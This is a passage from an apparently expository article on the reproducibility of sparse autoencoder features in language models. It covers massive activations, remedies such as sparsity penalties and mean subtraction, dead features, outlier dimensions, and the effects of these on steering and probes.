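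Another remedy adds a penalty β · Σⱼ zⱼ to the training objective. In the two-tile example, the strengths add up to 500, while a single aligned feature needs only 100, so the penalty favors the aligned feature. In GPT-2, a penalty with β = 0.3 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and barely changed the number of active features or the error outside PC1.

With the penalty, the number of partially aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, contrary to what the example would suggest. They still made up 73 percent of the top 50, but most of them now recurred. The penalty also needs careful tuning. In another set of GPT-2 runs with different training settings, the same β left only 53 features active, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

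SAEs that use such a penalty instead of a fixed k were stable from the start, with 95 to 100 percent of the top 50 recurring in all eight models tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) had already found that these SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the first token, but this works only if the massive activations are confined to that token. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7 percent because later tokens also have extreme values. If Llama's input lacks the special starting token, PC1 still holds 91 percent of the variance after the first token is excluded.

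For GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the importance measurement alone raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 5.5 to 70 percent. Leaving extreme tokens out of training is riskier if the SAE will later process them. A GPT-2 SAE trained without them raised the model's loss to 5.32 when inserted, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

### What still changes between runs

Removing PC1 makes the top of the ranking reproducible, but between 32 and 56 percent of all the SAE's features still fail to recur (last column of the table). The problem can be worse in larger SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 percent of the features recurred.

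*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied these remaining differences by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. It compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5 percent. Removing a random sample of stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as word fragments and punctuation.

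This result is compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features are the least reproducible, because tiles are only about 1 percent of features and so have little influence on an average over random samples.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features occupy similar subspaces in different runs, even though their individual directions differ. Much of the remaining instability may therefore have the same form as tiling, where several sets of features can describe the same part of the stream.

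Good reconstruction cannot show which set of features is right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) forced every feature to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and the SAEs still reconstructed activations well.

### Size and axis alignment

Rotating the activations would not solve either problem. PC1 would keep its share of the variance, so the total error would still hide how well the SAE reconstructs the rest. If we rotated an SAE's encoder and feature directions to match, it would have the same feature strengths and errors as before. The equivalent sets of tiles would also remain.

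Axis alignment could still affect how quickly an SAE learns. Adam changes each entry of the bias b by roughly the learning rate per step, so 20,000 steps at Delisle and Tan's rate of 0.0003 can move an entry by only about 6. That is too little to absorb an offset of −200 in one coordinate. If a rotation spread the offset evenly over Qwen-2.5-7B's 3,584 coordinates, each would have a magnitude of about 3.3, which the bias could learn in that time. The rotation would help with the constant offset on ordinary tokens, but not with the massive activations themselves.

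Coordinates that are large on nearly every token cause a different problem, dead features, which never become active. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace it to the mean activation μ. Before training, the input to feature i is

wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

where wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector. If μ is large, the constant first term outweighs the second. A coordinate that is always near 1,000 adds 10 to a feature with a weight of 0.01 and subtracts 10 from a feature with a weight of −0.01. The first feature is then active on every token, and the second on none.

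Simon and colleagues measure severity by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that the share of features whose input is negative on every one of 100,000 samples is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The share is almost zero for γ = 1 and about 42 percent for γ = 20. Since γ depends only on lengths, rotation does not change it either.

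The usual remedy is to subtract the mean, as Delisle and Tan did. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this cut the share of features that were dead before training from 98 percent to under 5 percent. The language models in the study were much less affected, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on all of them.

### Reading meaning into single coordinates

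Even with axis alignment, SAE features appear easier to interpret than the residual stream's own coordinates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what activated each direction and GPT-3.5 predict activations from the description. The coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, while SAE features scored higher, especially in early layers.

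A search for a feature that detects apostrophes shows how outlier dimensions can mislead. Of the four coordinates with the most extreme values on an apostrophe, the two highest and one of the two lowest were outlier dimensions. The fourth had many apostrophes among its largest values, but its moderate values came from a mixture of other tokens. It would have seemed like an apostrophe detector to someone who looked only at its strongest examples.

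In the same search, the SAE feature with the highest value on the apostrophe read mainly from an outlier dimension. This is one of the few direct observations of a learned feature aligned with an outlier dimension, but a single example does not show how common such features are.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give broader evidence that SAEs use features to represent dominant directions, though not specifically coordinate axes. They studied features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Many of these features formed pairs with opposite directions, and some pairs reconstructed PC1. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. When the researchers removed the subspace of these frequent features from the activations and trained a new SAE, very few frequent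 features appeared, which suggests that they reflect the residual stream rather than the training method.

A direct test of axis alignment would compute the kurtosis of each feature direction's coordinates, which should be about 3 if the axes are irrelevant. It would also need an SAE trained on rotated activations as a control, because Adam could align the SAE's own weights with the axes.

### Effects on steering and probes

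Choosing features by the distorted ranking can make it harder to control a model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by giving five features the strengths they had in a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. An edit counted as successful only if it changed the verb and a similar edit based on a different noun did not.

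With features from the ordinary top 50, the success rate was 0 percent in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, no better than with random features. Leaving aligned features out of the ranking raised it to 9, 32 and 4 percent, respectively. Training with PC1 removed raised it to 7, 38 and 2 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64 to 65 percent with every method. Neither remedy helped in Pythia-160M. Most gains were small in a second task, which involved identifying who receives an object.

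A related problem can arise when we use an SAE to interpret steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behavior. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examined vectors for seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal. All seven vectors had lengths outside the normal range for activations, so the SAE's encoder bias dominated the results. The same two features ranked highest for all seven vectors and for a vector of zeros. The study did not test whether outlier dimensions contributed.

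Removing PC1 barely affected probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Delisle and Tan trained probes for sentiment, emotion and news topics on 20 features from each SAE, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Probes on the full activations of Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 86.2 percent accuracy with PC1 and 86.3 percent without it.
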